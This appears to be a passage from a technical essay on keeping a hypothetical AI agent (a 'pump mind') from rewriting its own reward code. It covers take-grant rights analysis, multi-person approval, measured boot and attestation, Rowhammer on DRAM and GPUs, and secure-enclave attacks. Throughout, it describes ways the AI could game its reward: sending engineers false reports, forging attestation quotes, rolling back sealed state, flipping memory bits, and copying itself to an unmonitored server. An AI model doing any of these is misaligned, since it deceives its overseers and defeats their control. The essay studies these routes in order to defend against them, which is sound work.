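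Getting the hardware may be harder. Morello, delivered in 2021 (*CHERI under Fault Injection*, 2026), is an experimental board that Arm made in limited numbers (*Biting the CHERI bullet*, 2025). Microsoft developed CHERIoT, a smaller version of CHERI for embedded devices. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first CHERIoT chip, which runs at up to 250 MHz. The announcement's author co-founded the chip's manufacturer, SCI Semiconductor. When CHERIoT released version 1.0 of the platform in 2025, the company planned to begin mass production in 2026 (CHERIoT, 2025). The CHERI Research Centre in Cambridge is helping to standardise CHERI for RISC-V, a widely used family of processor designs. A 250 MHz chip is far too small to run a mind built on a large language model, but it could easily score a day's readings from 40 pumps.

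### Predicting where rights can spread

If programs can pass permissions to one another, the engineers will want to know in advance whether the mind could ever get permission to write to the reward code. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this kind of question for systems with an access matrix and a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't have it.

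They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, entirely out of permissions. Each cell of the tape is a subject, and the symbol in it is a right that the subject holds over itself. An "own" right links each cell to the next, and a further right marks the machine's position and state. Each command carries out one step of the computation. The right representing the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will.

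If commands can't create anything new, the question can be answered, but the work may grow exponentially with the size of the matrix. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result stands. That result doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. At the pump station, for example, no rights can spread while the matrix stays fixed.

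The take-grant model makes the question easier by allowing only four operations. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws a system as a graph in which arrows show who has which rights over what. The operations are:

- Take: if X has the take right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
- Grant: if X has the grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
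- Create: X can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: X can give up rights that it has.

An algorithm can then determine whether a program could ever get a given right, in time proportional to the size of the graph. The answer isn't always obvious. Suppose the reward updater has the take right over the mind, perhaps so that it can inspect the mind's files, and the mind has no rights over the updater. It looks as if rights could pass only from the mind to the updater. But if the updater cooperates, they can also pass the other way:

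1. The mind creates a folder and gets take and grant rights over it.
2. The updater takes the grant right over the folder from the mind.
3. The updater grants the folder the right to write to the reward code.
4. The mind takes that right from the folder.

Bishop's *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* concludes that cooperating subjects linked by take or grant arrows can share every right that any of them has, regardless of each arrow's direction or label. The engineers should therefore leave no take or grant arrow between the mind and the reward updater in either direction.

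Snyder also shows how to calculate the minimum number of subjects that must act before a right can move, which he calls conspiracy. In the example, the minimum is two, the mind and the updater. For a larger system, he draws a second graph linking subjects that can pass rights between them, and counts the subjects along the shortest path.

These models track who acquires a right, which is not quite what the engineers care about. The Tymshare user never acquired the right to write to BILL, so this kind of analysis would not have predicted the loss of the billing records. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that such analyses look only at the arrangement of permissions, so they miss how programs such as forwarders limit access. Such analyses can also miss what a program does for someone who has no permission. Harrison and colleagues also recommend deleting "reliable" subjects, those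 trusted not to give the right away, before the test. At the pump station, this would delete the engineers, who may be the mind's easiest means of access.

### Persuading the people who hold authority

Suppose the mind sends the engineers a false report that the evaluator undercounts the flow from six pumps, and attaches a supposedly corrected version that scores the mind too generously. If the engineers believe the report and install the file, every capability has worked as designed. Snyder's definition of theft allows for something similar. An owner of the stolen right can't grant it to anyone, but can help in other ways, because the owner "could be duped into participating". A capability system can't block the false correction without also blocking a true one, because the engineers would use the same tokens to install either.

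Adding people who can change the reward code raises the risk of a wrongly approved change if each can act alone, and lowers it if several have to agree, as under Saltzer and Schroeder's two-person rule. Suppose the mind sends one false request a week for 10,000 days, 1,428 in all. Each engineer is available on 90% of days and wrongly approves one request in a thousand, independently of the others.

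| Who has to approve | Chance that the mind ever succeeds | Chance that enough engineers are available on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| The only engineer | 76% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Both of two | 0.14% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 0.43% | 97% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 99% |

Any two of three seems sensible for a small station. One engineer could still use the calibration token alone, since the mind would gain little from its misuse.

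Each approval should cover one exact version of the code and expire soon. The engineers can arrange this by signing files with their own keys. If an approval were a general permission that stayed valid, the mind could persuade one engineer years after the other, and its chance of persuading both would rise from 0.14% to 58%.

The error rate in this example is made up, and the assumption of independence is probably too generous. The engineers may all read the same report, and a good enough story could convince all of them. If one request in 100,000 contained such a story, the mind's chance of success would be at least 1.4% however many engineers had to approve. A fourth or fifth signature would then add very little. Giving the approvers different evidence would help more, for example by having one of them measure the flow at the disputed pumps before reading the mind's report. Copies of the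 mind shouldn't count as separate approvers, because an argument that persuades one copy would probably persuade the others.

The engineers can also work out whom the mind can reach. Bishop's version of the take-grant model has rules for information as well as rights. If the mind can write to a log that a technician reads, and the technician writes to an engineer, the mind can get a message to the engineer. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, calculates how many participants it takes to pass information between two points. An approver whom the mind can't reach is safe from its arguments, but won't hear about real faults the mind finds in the evaluator. The engineers might therefore let two approvers read the mind's reports, have the third decide from the meter readings alone, and require the third's agreement to every change.

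Like the monitor's checks, an approval rule has to cover maintenance. If a technician can start the computer from a repair disk and edit the file without anyone else's approval, the mind only has to persuade that technician.

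## Read-only memory and attestation: keeping the reward code fixed and proving it

The engineers could store the reward code where nobody can rewrite it, so that even a technician who has been persuaded to change it can't. They could do this with several kinds of hardware, but the more permanent the storage, the harder it is to correct a mistake in the evaluator.

### Kinds of read-only storage

Page permissions, which blocked the mind's write in the earlier example, are the weakest kind of read-only protection, because whoever controls the page table can change them. OpenTitan's *SiVal ROM_EXT*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, lists 16 memory permissions that the chip's start-up code sets before handing control to the owner's software. That software can then rearrange ten of them.

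Fuses are bits on a chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A bit that is still 0 can change later unless the chip locks it. Fuses hold little data, so they suit a key or a hash of the approved evaluator better than the evaluator itself. Engineers can correct a mistake only if they left some fuses blank.

Mask ROM is more permanent because the manufacturer builds the code into the chip's metal layers. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes a first start-up program stored this way. Nobody can update it after manufacture, so the designers keep it as simple as possible.

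Even so, a processor can skip code in an unchanged ROM. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a chip with a second ROM that is more likely to contain mistakes, because each manufacturer customises it. Fuses hold signed corrections for this ROM. At start-up, the first ROM checks the signature, copies the corrections into working memory and sets registers that redirect the processor to them whenever it reaches a faulty instruction. If the pump mind could set such registers, it could replace the scoring function without changing the ROM. The first ROM therefore locks the registers before it continues.

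If the newest correction has a bad signature, the first ROM uses the previous one. An attacker who could burn fuses but not sign corrections might therefore be able to corrupt the newest correction and bring back the mistake it fixed.

The last option is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, which the mind can reach only by sending messages. Engineers can still update its software by signing a new version, but so can anyone who steals the signing key. The key and the people who hold it are therefore part of the trusted computing base. OpenTitan's ROM holds several of the manufacturer's keys, and the factory can disable a stolen one in new chips, but this doesn't protect chips it has already made.

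| Storage | What could still change the code that runs | Correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Page permissions | Anything that controls the kernel | Easy, through the reward updater |
| Fuses | Burning bits that are still blank | Possible while blank fuses remain |
| Mask ROM | Swapping the chip, or redirecting the processor | Needs a new chip, unless the design allows patches |
| Separate chip | An update signed with a stolen or misused key | Needs a signed update |

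The evaluator will probably need corrections. seL4's C code had about one defect in every 54 lines, counting those found before and during its proof. At that rate, a 500-line evaluator would start with about nine, though scoring code is easier to write than a kernel. Suppose one defect lets the pump mind earn 0.9 a day instead of 0.6. The mind gains an extra 9 if the engineers fix the defect after 30 days, but an extra 3,000 over 10,000 days if the evaluator is in mask ROM and nobody replaces the chip.

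It therefore seems better to put only a small loader in ROM and keep the evaluator in memory that a signed update can change. The loader checks the engineers' signature before it runs anything. But it may accept an old evaluator that the engineers signed before they found a mistake in it, so they need a way to check which version is running.

### Measured start-up

In a measured start-up, each program hashes the next one before starting it, and a protected register accumulates the hashes. On many computers the register is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Each hash of a program is called a measurement, and adding one to the register is called extending it:

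$$\text{new} = \text{hash}\big(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement}\big)$$

The bars mean that the old value and the measurement are joined end to end. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents an open-source start-up system, explains that extending is the only way to modify the register. It returns to its starting value only when the computer restarts. On the evaluator's computer, the process has three stages:

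1. The ROM hashes the loader, extends the register with the result and starts the loader.
2. The loader does the same for the kernel.
3. The kernel does the same for the evaluator.

A toy hash shows how this works. It treats the data as one number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Each program below has two two-digit "bytes", and the register starts at 00. The loader, for example, is 3052, which hashes to 85.

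| Program | Code | Measurement | Old value joined to measurement | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 30 52 | 85 | 00 85 | 47 |
| Kernel | 74 16 | 93 | 47 93 | 48 |
| Approved evaluator | 20 71 | 89 | 48 89 | 66 |
| Evaluator with one byte altered | 20 72 | 61 | 48 61 | 24 |

Changing 71 to 72 in the reward code changes the final value from 66 to 24. Once running, the altered evaluator might extend the register again to hide the change. This works with the toy hash, because extending by 64 brings the value back to 66. A real hash such as SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible values, so finding an extension that restores the original value would take about that many guesses.

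An altered kernel could report the approved evaluator's hash while starting a different evaluator, but the loader would already have recorded the altered kernel's hash. Nothing measures the ROM, so everyone has to trust whoever made it.

The signature check stops unsigned code from running. Measurement doesn't block code, but it complements the check because the register identifies the exact version that was allowed to run.

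The register can record only things that stay the same from one start to the next, so TianoCore excludes values such as clock readings and fan speeds. The evaluator's monthly calibration factor is a problem because each adjustment would change the expected value. By convention, TianoCore uses separate registers for code and settings. The pump engineers could do the same, so that a new calibration factor wouldn't change the value for the code.

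### Remote attestation

The engineers also need to read the register from another machine, without relying on software that the mind may have altered. This is called remote attestation. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), names the roles. The Attester produces evidence about itself, the Verifier evaluates the evidence, and the Relying Party decides how to act on the result. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values that the Verifier should expect.

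At the pump station, the Attester is the evaluator's computer and the Verifier is a machine in the engineers' office. The learner is the Relying Party, because it has to decide whether to use the day's score. The engineers supply the reference values. A check goes like this:

1. The Verifier sends the evaluator's computer a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, call this signed report a quote.
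3. The computer returns the quote with a log of the separate measurements.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then recalculates the register's value from the log. In the toy example, it expects 66. If it gets 24, the log shows that the evaluator's measurement was 61 instead of 89.
5. The Verifier signs its verdict. The learner uses the score only if the verdict is favourable and recent.

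The log can stay in ordinary memory, because if the mind edited it, it would no longer produce the value in the quote.

Without the nonce, the mind could save a quote, alter the evaluator, and then send the saved quote every day. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes this kind of replay. Even with the nonce, the mind could forward it to a second computer that runs the approved evaluator and return that computer's quote. To prevent this, the Verifier should accept only the key of the station's own TPM, not the keys of other chips from the same manufacturer.

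### What a valid quote doesn't show

A quote identifies code but doesn't show that the code is right. If the engineers approve an evaluator that counts recirculated water as delivered, attestation will keep confirming that this evaluator is in place. Attestation also won't reveal a fault introduced before the engineers calculated the value they check quotes against, which is a particular worry if the mind helps build the tools that produce the code.

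A quote also doesn't show that the learner uses the evaluator's output. The approved evaluator could calculate a reward of 0.3 while the learner reads 1 from another file. To prevent this, the evaluator could sign each score and its date with a key that the TPM releases only when the register has the expected value. The learner would then have to check the signature, so the learner's code would need protection too.

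A quote also covers only one machine. If the mind copied itself to a rented server, where no evaluator scores it and no learner changes it, the station's quote would stay the same. The engineers could look for copies by watching network traffic and payments, but valid quotes from every known machine wouldn't rule out a copy on an unknown one.

The hardest limit to deal with is the age of the measurement. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that values from start-up may be old by the time the device signs them. If the evaluator's computer last restarted 300 days ago, today's quote describes the code that it loaded then. If the mind has since used a kernel bug to rewrite the evaluator in memory, the register still has the value 66.

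### Checking the code while it runs

Security researchers call this gap between measurement and use the time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Restarting the computer every day limits the gap to a day. The Verifier could also ask for new measurements of the running code, but a single check is easy to avoid.

Suppose the mind alters the evaluator for one minute a day, while the evaluator calculates the score, and then restores it. A check at one random moment each day has a 1 in 1,440 chance of catching this. On average, the mind could continue for nearly four years before being caught and gain about 576 in reward. If it could tell when a check was about to start, it could restore the code first and never be caught. Checking during the scoring minute would help, but the mind might still change the code just after the check.

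De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe RATA, a better method for small devices. It records when the program memory last changed, so restoring the old code doesn't hide the change. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), one version of RATA writes the time from a clock into protected memory whenever it detects a modification. Another version, for devices without a clock, links each change to the Verifier's latest challenge.

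If the pump engineers last updated the evaluator on 1 March and the recorded date is 14 June, somebody else has changed it. The check is also fast, because the device usually has to report only the time of the last change instead of hashing all its code again. This check would suit the evaluator, which should change only when the engineers update it, but it would be much less useful for the mind, whose parameters the learner changes every night.

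An attacker can also make unmodified code do the wrong thing, for example by corrupting data that determines which instruction runs next. Control-flow attestation addresses this by recording the path a program takes through its code. The Verifier compares this path with the paths the program should be able to take. But *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such schemes still assume that memory keeps what programs write to it.

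### Rowhammer

That assumption sometimes fails. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program that reads the same rows often enough between refreshes can flip some bits in neighbouring rows.

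The pump mind would need only memory it is allowed to read. The processor would check each read against the page table and allow it, because it isn't a write. The seL4 proofs don't help either, since they assume that memory changes only when something writes to it.

One flipped bit could change the reward. Suppose the evaluator divides the day's flow by a target of 1,000 cubic metres and caps the result at 1. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000. If the first 1 flips to 0, the target becomes 488, and a flow of 600 scores 1 instead of 0.6. The start-up register would not change, and a new measurement would detect the flip only if it included the target.

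In practice, the mind would have trouble choosing which bit flips, because only some cells are weak enough. Attackers usually aim for page tables, which are often in the same DRAM. A useful flip there can give a program access to memory that the kernel had blocked, and the program can then change that memory with ordinary writes.

Memory makers have added defences against Rowhammer, but researchers keep getting past them. In 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google announced Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on DDR5, a recent generation of DRAM. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and could take full control of a computer in under two minutes. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Phoenix* that the built-in defences had considerably fewer blind spots than those of the previous generation,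 but enough remained for the attack to work. The ETH group also said the error correction built into DDR5 chips does not stop Rowhammer, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025).

### Rowhammer on GPUs

A mind built on a large neural network would probably run on graphics processors (GPUs), and so would an evaluator that is a trained reward model. *GPUHammer* (2025), the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA's GPUs, found eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on two other GPU models. It used such flips to alter a neural network's stored parameters and reduce its accuracy. Flipping bits in a reward model's parameters could change its scores too, though raising a particular score would take more precise changes than reducing the model's accuracy.

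Three more attacks in April 2026 altered the GPU's own page tables and used them to take control of the host computer. Two worked only with the computer's IOMMU, the hardware that restricts where devices can write in memory, turned off. The third worked even with it on, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. So the IOMMU, the remedy for a network card that overwrites the evaluator, may not be enough against a GPU.

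In 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction. The GPU is then thought to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one wrong bit in the block and detect, but not correct, two. If three or more bits are wrong, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. Error correction was enough against the early attacks because they flipped so few bits.

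Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to cause many more. They compare the number of flips per gigabyte on the A6000, with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

On another model, the A5000, GPUThor caused about 377,000 flips per gigabyte. Lin and colleagues tested a small part of memory on four GPU models and found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

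They then turned error correction on. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each made the GPU unusable until a reset. They also took full control of the host computer. Detecting an error didn't always prevent the takeover, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds afterward. Preparing the takeover took about four days, which a mind with 10,000 days could easily spare.

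The attack has limits. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the newer GPUs they tested or those with other kinds of memory, including HBM, which is common in data centres. Their takeover with error correction turned on also assumed that the attacker had the GPU to itself. That would be realistic for a mind with its own GPU, but less so for one that shares it with other users.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, customers should keep error correction on but not treat it as a complete defence, and a driver update alone won't fix the problem. NVIDIA also recommends using the IOMMU and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. Lin and colleagues caution that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a monitor that relies on it could miss a long attack.

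Attestation could make such monitoring harder to evade. Herrmann and colleagues' prototype, HammerWatch, extends a TPM register with reports of memory errors and of rows that a program has read unusually often. An attacker who later controls the kernel can stop new reports but can't erase old ones, and the Verifier treats a missing reply as a sign of compromise. In tests on 20,000 simulated access patterns, HammerWatch reliably distinguished attacks from normal use, but it doesn't prevent attacks. As with crashes, the score given after an alarm must not give the mind a reason to trigger one.

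Rowhammer affects only rows close to the ones a program reads, so the evaluator is safest outside any DRAM that the mind uses. The pump evaluator is small enough to run in the internal memory of a separate chip, which usually isn't DRAM. A large reward model would need its own GPU, on which the mind can't run programs.

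## Secure enclaves: running the evaluator on hardware the mind controls

The access controls described so far rely on a kernel, a chip or a second computer that the mind can't alter. Suppose the pump engineers live far from the station and have made the mind the administrator of the station's computer. The mind installs updates, restarts the computer and can replace the kernel, so it can also rewrite the page tables.

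Cloud customers run programs on computers whose owner controls the operating system. Secure enclaves protect those programs from the owner. Engineers could use an enclave in the same way to protect the evaluator from a mind that controls the hardware. Everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, is called the host. The host starts the enclave, gives it processor time and carries its data.

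An enclave removes the kernel from the trusted computing base but adds the chip's maker. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that users of Intel's design must trust its firmware and supply chain, while users of AMD's must trust a security processor and the system that distributes its keys.

### The life of an SGX enclave

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of one program. The pump evaluator would go through six stages:

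1. Load: the host copies the evaluator's code and starting data into protected memory, one page at a time. Nothing in these pages is secret yet, because the host can read the file it copies from.
2. Measure: the processor hashes the pages as the host adds them, and fixes the result before the enclave can run. An altered evaluator would still start, but with a different measurement.
3. Attest: the evaluator creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. A separate enclave supplied by Intel signs a quote containing the measurement and the public key, and the engineers' office checks it.
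4. Receive secrets: the office uses the public key to encrypt the key for signing scores. The host carries this message but can't read it, because the private key never leaves the enclave.
5. Compute: the evaluator reads the day's flow records, then calculates and signs the score. If the mind's kernel tries to read the enclave's memory, it gets a string of ones, and the processor ignores any write. The processor also encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the DRAM.
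6. Seal: the enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so the evaluator encrypts whatever it needs to keep and gives the file to the host. The processor derives the encryption key from a secret of its own and the enclave's measurement. The same evaluator can get the key again after a restart, but an altered one gets a different key.

Updating the evaluator changes its measurement, so the new version can't open the file the old version sealed. The engineers can have the processor derive the sealing key from their signing key instead of from the measurement. Anyone who stole the signing key could then write a program that opens the file.

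Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. The pump evaluator has to run for 27 years, so it would outlast that support by about two decades.

### Enclosing a whole virtual machine

Intel is concentrating on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. The engineers could move the evaluator into either without rewriting it, and it would have far more memory. But the virtual machine's operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a bug in how it handles network messages could give the mind access to the virtual machine.

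| Product | What it protects | What enforces the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | Part of one program | The processor |
| TDX | A virtual machine | The processor and Intel's signed firmware |
| SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor and AMD's security processor |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Work sent to the GPU by a protected virtual machine | The GPU, together with TDX or SEV-SNP |

To protect a virtual machine's memory, TDX has Intel's firmware manage the machine's page tables, which the processor encrypts. SEV-SNP instead uses a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory. AMD's security processor sets up this table when the computer starts.

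If the evaluator is a large reward model, it would also need a confidential GPU. The virtual machine first checks the GPU's own attestation, and the two then encrypt the data that passes between them. The enclave on the main processor is still needed, so a flaw in either the enclave or the GPU can expose the reward model.

### Three layouts for the pump station

Engineers could put the evaluator in an enclave and leave the mind outside. The mind could then administer the host but could not rewrite the running evaluator or sign its own scores.

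Designers could also put the mind in an enclave and leave the evaluator outside. This would make it harder for thieves to copy the mind's parameters or for a hostile host to change them, but it wouldn't protect the evaluator. SGX lets an enclave write to the ordinary memory of the program that loaded it, so the mind could tamper with an evaluator in that program, and the evaluator couldn't inspect the mind.

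If the mind and the evaluator each had their own enclave, they could check each other's attestation quotes and encrypt their messages. This would suit a station that rents its computer from a company the engineers don't trust, since the company couldn't alter the score or copy the mind.

| Layout | Attacks it blocks | Attacks it leaves open | Inspecting the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator enclosed | Mind rewrites the evaluator or forges a score | Mind misuses its powers as host | Possible |
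| Mind enclosed | Host copies or changes the mind | Mind attacks the evaluator | Difficult |
| Each enclosed separately | All of the attacks blocked above | Whoever runs the host misuses its powers | Difficult |

A mind inside an enclave is harder to inspect because the enclave blocks engineers as well as attackers. TDX normally prevents the host from reading a virtual machine's memory, so the engineers couldn't read the mind's notes or plans. They might also miss a routine that restores the mind's old parameters every morning, since the launch measurement covers only what the host loaded at the start.

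Debug mode would let the engineers see inside the enclave, but it gives the same view to anyone else who controls the host. They could instead include a program in the enclave that reports on the mind. A mind that can edit software inside the enclave might change that program, so the engineers would need a kernel there to separate the program from the mind, and would again face the problem of separating processes. Whoever runs the host can at least still switch off a mind inside the enclave.

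For the pump station, putting only the evaluator in the enclave seems best, because the engineers need to see what the mind is doing more than they need to hide it from the host. They would be even safer if they could take the administrator role away from the mind.

### What the host still controls

The mind controls the host hardware, so it decides whether the evaluator runs at all. For example, after a storm breaks half the pumps, it could leave the enclave switched off to avoid a low score and blame a power cut. The learner should therefore treat the score as 0 until a valid one arrives, as it would after a crash.

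The host also supplies the evaluator's clock. Suppose the evaluator deducts points for any pump that stays broken for more than three days. If the mind runs the clock at a third of its normal speed, it gets nine days to fix the pump. The evaluator could request a signed time from the engineers' office, with a nonce to stop the mind from reusing an old reply. The mind could still delay the reply, so the evaluator would learn only that the current time is no earlier than the one stated.

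Inputs come through the host too. Even if the meters sign their readings, the mind can withhold them.

A less obvious danger is that the host can attack a program by sending false replies to its ordinary requests. In 2013, Stephen Checkoway and Hovav Shacham named these Iago attacks, after the character who lies to Othello. A program usually accepts whatever its kernel returns. When it requests more memory, for example, it expects the address of a free area. Checkoway and Shacham showed that a hostile kernel could return an address already in use, making a protected program overwrite its own data and eventually run code that the kernel had chosen.

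At the pump station, the evaluator might request memory for the day's flow records and receive from the host the address of its own daily target. It would then overwrite the target with the first reading, and the hardware would allow this because the write came from the enclave's own code. The evaluator should make as few requests as possible and check each reply, for example by rejecting any address that overlaps memory it already uses. A protected virtual machine has its own operating system to handle most requests, but its disk and network drivers still have to process replies from the host.

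### Rolling the evaluator back

The evaluator's sealed file is on a disk that the mind controls. The mind can't read or alter the file, but it can keep old copies. An old copy still decrypts correctly, because neither the processor's secret nor the evaluator's measurement has changed.

Suppose the evaluator can't inspect all 40 pumps every day, so it picks four at random and gives 0 if any of them is broken. If ten pumps are broken, the chance that it picks none of them is about 30%. After a bad result, the mind could discard the score, restart the enclave with that morning's file and let the evaluator pick a new random four. It would need 3.3 tries on average to get a good score, and that score would have a valid signature and the right date.

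The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. On day 214, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator opens its file, which has the number 213, and checks that the counter also shows 213.
2. It raises the counter to 214.
3. It picks four pumps and seals the choice in a new file with the number 214.
4. It requests the readings for those pumps and signs the score.

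If the mind restores the morning's file, the file's number will no longer match the counter and the evaluator won't run. The new file's number matches, but the file contains the same four pumps.

If the power failed after the counter went up but before the file was saved, no file would have the right number, and the engineers would have to repair the evaluator's state. Saving the file before raising the counter would avoid this, but the mind could then interrupt the evaluator several times between the two steps, collect several files numbered 214 and try each of them.

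The counter must also be secure. *Hello Again* (2026) examined the counters that ordinary PCs keep in their flash memory chips to detect this kind of rollback. It found that one manufacturer's chips could leak the key that protects the counter. It also found weaknesses in how Intel and AMD systems used such chips, and those in AMD systems allowed an attack even when the chip had no flaw. These attacks used a custom circuit board, so they require physical access to the machine.

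The engineers could instead keep the counter on the office computer, which already checks the quotes. But the station would then depend every day on a computer outside the mind's control. If the connection is reliable enough for that and the evaluator is small, they might as well run the whole evaluator in the office.

### Side channels

An enclave can leak secrets even if the host can't read its memory. The host may be able to see which parts of memory the evaluator uses, how long each step takes, or when encrypted data changes. Security researchers call these side channels.

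Leaks matter here even though the aim is to keep the mind from changing the reward code, not from reading it. The evaluator holds the key that signs scores, so a mind that learned this key could sign a score of 1 every day without changing the evaluator.

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses an enclave accesses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung et al., 2020) showed that someone with physical access to the machine could use those addresses to reconstruct detailed patterns of an enclave's activity. Such an attack could reveal which four pumps the evaluator chose, so the evaluator should read the records of all 40 in the same order every day.

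Other attacks need only the host's software. SEV-SNP lets the host move encrypted pages in memory, and the same data always encrypts to the same result at a given address. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used both properties in their Heracles attack to recover cryptographic keys and passwords from a protected virtual machine. *SKYFALL* describes how the host can also recover a virtual machine's data from what remains in an AMD processor's cache.

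AMD treats many side channels as outside the protection it offers. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit for measuring such leaks, describes the toolkit's techniques as known, documented and out of scope, though AMD's Zen 5 processors have features meant to address some of them. AMD's *TDXRay* responds in much the same way to a tool that traces how virtual machines under Intel's TDX use memory. Evaluator developers therefore have to prevent many leaks themselves, by writing code whose timing and memory use don't depend on its secrets.

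### Breaking the enclave from the host's software

Several recent attacks on SEV-SNP went further and let the host change protected memory. In one called Fabricked, the host caused the security processor's writes to be dropped while the processor was setting up the table that records who owns each memory page. Tom's Hardware reports that SEV-SNP still reported a successful start. The host could then read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD released firmware updates.

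XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) achieves similar results with a different method. The host redirected the security processor's reads and writes to a device under its own control, so the start-up checks passed even though the real table was never ready. Both attacks violated the assumption that the security processor's writes to memory arrive there.

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* concerns a host setting that could make the security processor copy out-of-date memory and lose a virtual machine's latest changes. This would roll back a running program, and a counter for sealed files might not detect it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the seed of the attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with the seed could make an insecure machine look fully updated.

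These attacks are especially relevant to the pump mind because they require only control of the host, which it has as administrator. The engineers can install fixes as they appear and have the office reject quotes from older firmware, but the mind may learn of a flaw before the chip maker does.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers attacked enclaves by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module:

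| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX memory; access to SEV-SNP virtual machines |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
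| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Control of protected memory and forged measurements on TDX |

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks disproved the assumption that someone who sees only encrypted memory learns nothing useful. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same, and an observer can recognise repeated values. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment for WireTap was available second-hand.

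In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that still had fully trusted status, and could then sign quotes for software running outside any enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer. On AMD's processors, they recovered signing keys even from code written to avoid timing leaks. At the pump station, a mind with the attestation key could run "return 1" in ordinary memory and send the office a valid quote for the approved evaluator.

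Battering RAM broke a different assumption, that each memory address maps to its own location in DRAM. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack's interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the attack needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* exploited the assumption that memory returns whatever the processor last wrote. Their interposer drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) says it was the first attack to change the contents of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading them. De Meulemeester and colleagues gave their own virtual machine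 the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed remote attestation. They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory, and restored the original data so that it kept running without detecting the attack.

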